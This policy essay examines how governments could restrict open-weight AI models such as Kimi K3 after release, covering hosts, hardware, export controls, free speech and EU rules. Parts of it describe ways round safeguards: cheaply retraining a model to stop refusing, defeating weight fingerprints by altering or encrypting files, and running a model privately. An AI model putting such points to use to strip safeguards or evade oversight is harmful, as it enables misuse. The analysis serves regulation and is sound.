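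The framework excludes open models, and under one of its clauses it cannot be read as restricting them after release. Chinese open models therefore face no government test under it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, the critic of chip tracking, says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, points out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same.

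Government testers examine Chinese models. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service before the company published the weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

Officials said in August that they might extend the framework to open models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had still not published the framework, and that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The government has also added audits. AP reports that in September the heads of the largest AI companies agreed, in a voluntary accord, to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. An auditor can warn a company against publishing a model, but the accord gives nobody the power to forbid it.

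### What the EU can order

The European Union has gone further by passing legislation. The AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed open models from some paperwork, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including appointing a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

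Since August, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a developer can publish once it has notified the Commission and done its own tests.

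A withdrawal order would cut off a closed model's users in Europe, much as the June order cut off users everywhere. The developer of an open model could only take the files off its own pages and close its own European service, so the threat of a fine would be much more effective before publication than after.

Most people who alter a published model fall outside the rules for developers. The Commission's guidelines treat someone as the developer of a modified model only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training compute. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who does this may still break other laws, but these rules don't require them to test the modified model or report what it can do.

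### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

After a model's weights are published, what a government can still influence depends on what people need to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s.

In practice a host needs more chips, because they must also hold the text of every conversation while the model works on it. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the realistic minimum is five servers, or 40 chips. These have 3.2 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves 400 gigabytes for conversations. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $1 million, not counting the servers, cables and electricity.

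Few people or small businesses will spend that to run one model. Most users of Kimi K3 will pay a company that has already bought the chips and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Governments can regulate such a host, even though the developer can't control how the model is used, because the host can be identified and located and has to buy or rent AI chips.

A 2.8-terabyte model file is easy to move. It downloads in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Governments that want to act on a very large open model after its release therefore have a much better chance of controlling the hardware that runs it than the file.

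Smaller models need much less hardware. Storing each weight in fewer bits also reduces the hardware needed, and at four bits per weight a model usually loses little ability.

| Model | Weights | H100s at one byte per weight | H100s at half a byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 9 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 1 | 1 |

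These figures cover only the weights. At half a byte per parameter, the smallest model in the table needs about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Its user doesn't need a data centre chip, a hosting provider, an account or a licence.

Newer chips also weaken the control. Ten of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold Kimi K3 at one byte per weight. An ordinary server with three terabytes of standard memory can even run the whole model without AI chips, though slowly. This is possible because large models usually use only a small share of their weights for each word. The slow answers would be a problem for a company with customers, but might be fast enough for one person planning an attack over several months.

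Most chip rules have thresholds too high to cover an installation of this size. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad starts at the equivalent of 750 H100s for each Chinese customer, about twenty times what Kimi K3 needs. Satellites can detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Among the proposals for an international agreement, only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold close to this size, allowing more than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites. That limit would cover Kimi K3 running on 18 H100s but not DeepSeek-V3 running on nine.

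### Acting on hosts

A government can expect much more from hosts that run a model themselves and sell its answers than from those that rent out bare machines. Hosts that run the model see every request, so they can apply the same filters and bans as the developer of a closed model. The others let customers install whatever they like. They normally do not look at customers' files, and their billing records do not show which model is running. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a customer could run Kimi K3 for a day for about $2,900, which would not attract attention at a large cloud company.

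A law could require the second kind of host to check for forbidden models. The host could compare customers' files with digital fingerprints of the published weights, but even a slight change to the weights breaks the match, and customers can encrypt their files. Identity checks would be more dependable. They would not reveal which model a customer was running, but they would help investigators who had traced an attack to a machine find out who rented it.

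The US government has considered several ways of putting pressure on hosts and users of Chinese models:

- In 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios.
- Officials discussed an advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discouraging the use of Chinese models.
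- In November 2026 officials were considering making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Of these, liability would change hosts' behaviour most. A company that had to pay for breaches would screen customers, add filters or drop the model. But liability would not affect private copies, and careful hosts might withdraw a model that honest customers use because they could not estimate the cost of a lawsuit.

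Disclosure would at least show how widely the models are used. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its own models on a version of Kimi. Cursor's users may not know that this model is based on a Chinese open model. A government that banned hosts from offering Kimi by name would miss models derived from it unless developers had to declare which models they had built on.

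Governments can restrict models more easily through public procurement, because refusing to buy products that contain certain models requires no new power over private users. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, lists procurement bans among the measures that US lawmakers and companies were pursuing in October instead of a general ban. These rules protect government systems and take some customers away from the developers, but they do not stop someone who sells nothing to the government from using the models to commit a crime.

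Download sites are the weakest of these points of control, because sites in China could keep offering a model after Hugging Face deleted it. Deletion might work better against versions with the safeguards removed, because fewer people keep copies of those.

### Where export controls still apply

Export controls stopped Claude Fable within hours, but it is unclear whether they could do anything about a model like Kimi K3. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints".

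A chokepoint in this sense exists only where the government can regulate a company that has something the user lacks. Anthropic had the Fable weights, a chipmaker has the chips that a foreign host needs, and an American host runs the service that a foreign customer wants. A licence requirement can bind any of these companies, but not a person who already has the weights and enough memory to run them.

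In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public, as Gomes notes. Chris McGuire, the former official, told ChinaTalk in June that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. The June letter therefore imposed a new restriction on one company while the government was not enforcing its existing general rule for closed weights.

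Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List after officials accused Moonshot of copying American models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). American companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the list with specified goods, software or technology. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips and cloud services for its next model. It would not remove files already published, and a company that downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 sends nothing to Moonshot.

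Even so, a listing might frighten American companies away from the model. Lawyers at National Law Review warn that the way a company interacts with a Chinese model can create a risk of breaking export rules, and many companies would rather switch models than find out what the rules allow. By mid-October the government had not listed any of the developers over copying, according to Zhou, and in November The Straits Times reported that officials had still not imposed restrictions or punishment.

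### Objections to a ban

Tests of Chinese open models support the case for tougher action. CNAS (2026) cites five reports by CAISI, the US government's testing body, that found significant security weaknesses in these models. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

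That is a good reason to regulate hosts but a weaker reason to ban the models. A host can put its own filter in front of any model, and even if a model had better safeguards, someone running it privately could remove them.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out that export controls govern what leaves a country, but US officials were proposing to use them on what American companies bring in. The article also questions the accusation that prompted the proposal, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the output of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denies it, and the dates support the denial. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left about 18 days of access, the last 15 of them just before the release. Moonshot could still have trained on the output of earlier American models.

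A ban on open-weight models would also be hard to enforce. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) examines whether anyone could implement a ban and how it would affect countries' control over their own technology. Officials would have to decide how much a model must be altered before it counts as a new one. They would also need to find copies on private machines, which would usually mean searching those machines. Because other countries would keep using the models, American companies would face foreign competitors with cheaper tools.

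A rule on hosts avoids most of these problems because the companies it covers offer their services openly. But it would not affect private use, so it would miss the user whom it is most important to stop under the pathogen ban.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

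The nearest precedent is encryption software, which the US government treated as a weapon under its export laws in the 1990s. In 1999 an appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in a case about whether source code is protected speech, but it withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected. *Banning What Beats Us*, a newsletter essay by PolisPandit, simplifies this history into a clear defeat, in which a federal court ruled that source code is protected speech and the government backed down.

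In a 2001 case, by contrast, a court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, which a website had already published. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but it upheld the order because it targeted what the program did, not any idea the program expressed.

A government could defend a rule on weights in the same way, by arguing that the rule restricts a model's ability to help build a pathogen and does not target anyone's opinions. Weights are also harder to see as expression than source code is, since no person wrote them or can read them. But researchers publish weights partly to communicate their results, and people use the models to produce all kinds of speech.

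If a court did treat weights as speech, approval before release would be the hardest requirement to defend, because American judges are most suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself to stop a film and to carry the burden of proof. A licensing law for models that followed this pattern would give officials a short deadline and make them justify each refusal to a judge. Testers would then have weeks rather than months to find a dangerous ability. Rules on hosts would probably be easier to defend, because they regulate a commercial service.

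### China's proposed export controls

China's government is the one with direct legal power over the strongest open models. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls that could apply to AI models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

In July, the Trivium China Podcast episode *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of training data and model weights abroad. President Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech. The hosts described a government trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, their security risks and its control over them.

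Developers have not stopped publishing. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the proposal.

People abroad can download publicly posted weights, so a limit on exporting weights would in practice be a limit on publishing them. Chinese regulators could let developers share weights with identified users inside China, but one of those users could post the file abroad. Regulators could also keep the strongest models closed, which would work for future models but not for those already published.

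If the Chinese government adopted such controls, it could stop the next Kimi model from becoming public with one decision, which the US government cannot do with any of the measures it has discussed. But it might not block the models that other governments worry about. A ministry concerned with competitiveness could hold back a harmless but commercially valuable model and allow the release of one that is good at hacking. Foreign companies and researchers who have built on Chinese models would also depend on decisions in Beijing, as Anthropic's customers depended on Washington in June. Unlike those customers, they could keep running the versions they had downloaded.

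So each government can block releases by its own developers but very few others. If the United States and China both required approval before release, their rules would cover most of today's strongest open models. They would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, which is regulated by the EU, whose powers start after a model is released.

### Testing control through hosts

Before passing a law, governments could test how much they can achieve through cloud hosts. The cheapest test would be to pose as a customer. A government laboratory would create a new company and use it to try to run a large open model, with its safeguards removed, at 50 cloud companies in different countries. It would record how many refused, how many asked who owned the new company and how many noticed the model within a month. If nearly all accepted the customer and none noticed the model, a law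 that only told hosts to be careful would achieve very little.

When police find that a criminal used an open model in an attack, they could record whether it ran on a commercial service, a rented machine or the criminal's own hardware. Requiring filters and account bans would be worthwhile if most cases involved commercial services, but checks before release would be a better use of effort if most involved criminals' own computers.

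The effect of deleting models from download sites can also be measured. Hugging Face could remove one set of altered models and leave a similar set in place, then track how quickly copies reappeared there and on other sites and how many people downloaded them.

The hardest thing to measure is how long the hardware requirement will last. Testers could compress a strong open model to one byte, half a byte and a quarter of a byte per weight, and give each version the same hacking and biology tests. Each year they could find the smallest open model that matched Kimi K3's July 2026 scores. If the memory needed for those abilities fell by two-thirds each year, abilities that now require 35 H100s would require only one after a little over three years. If it fell by 90% each year, this would take about eighteen months, which is how long most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take to start.
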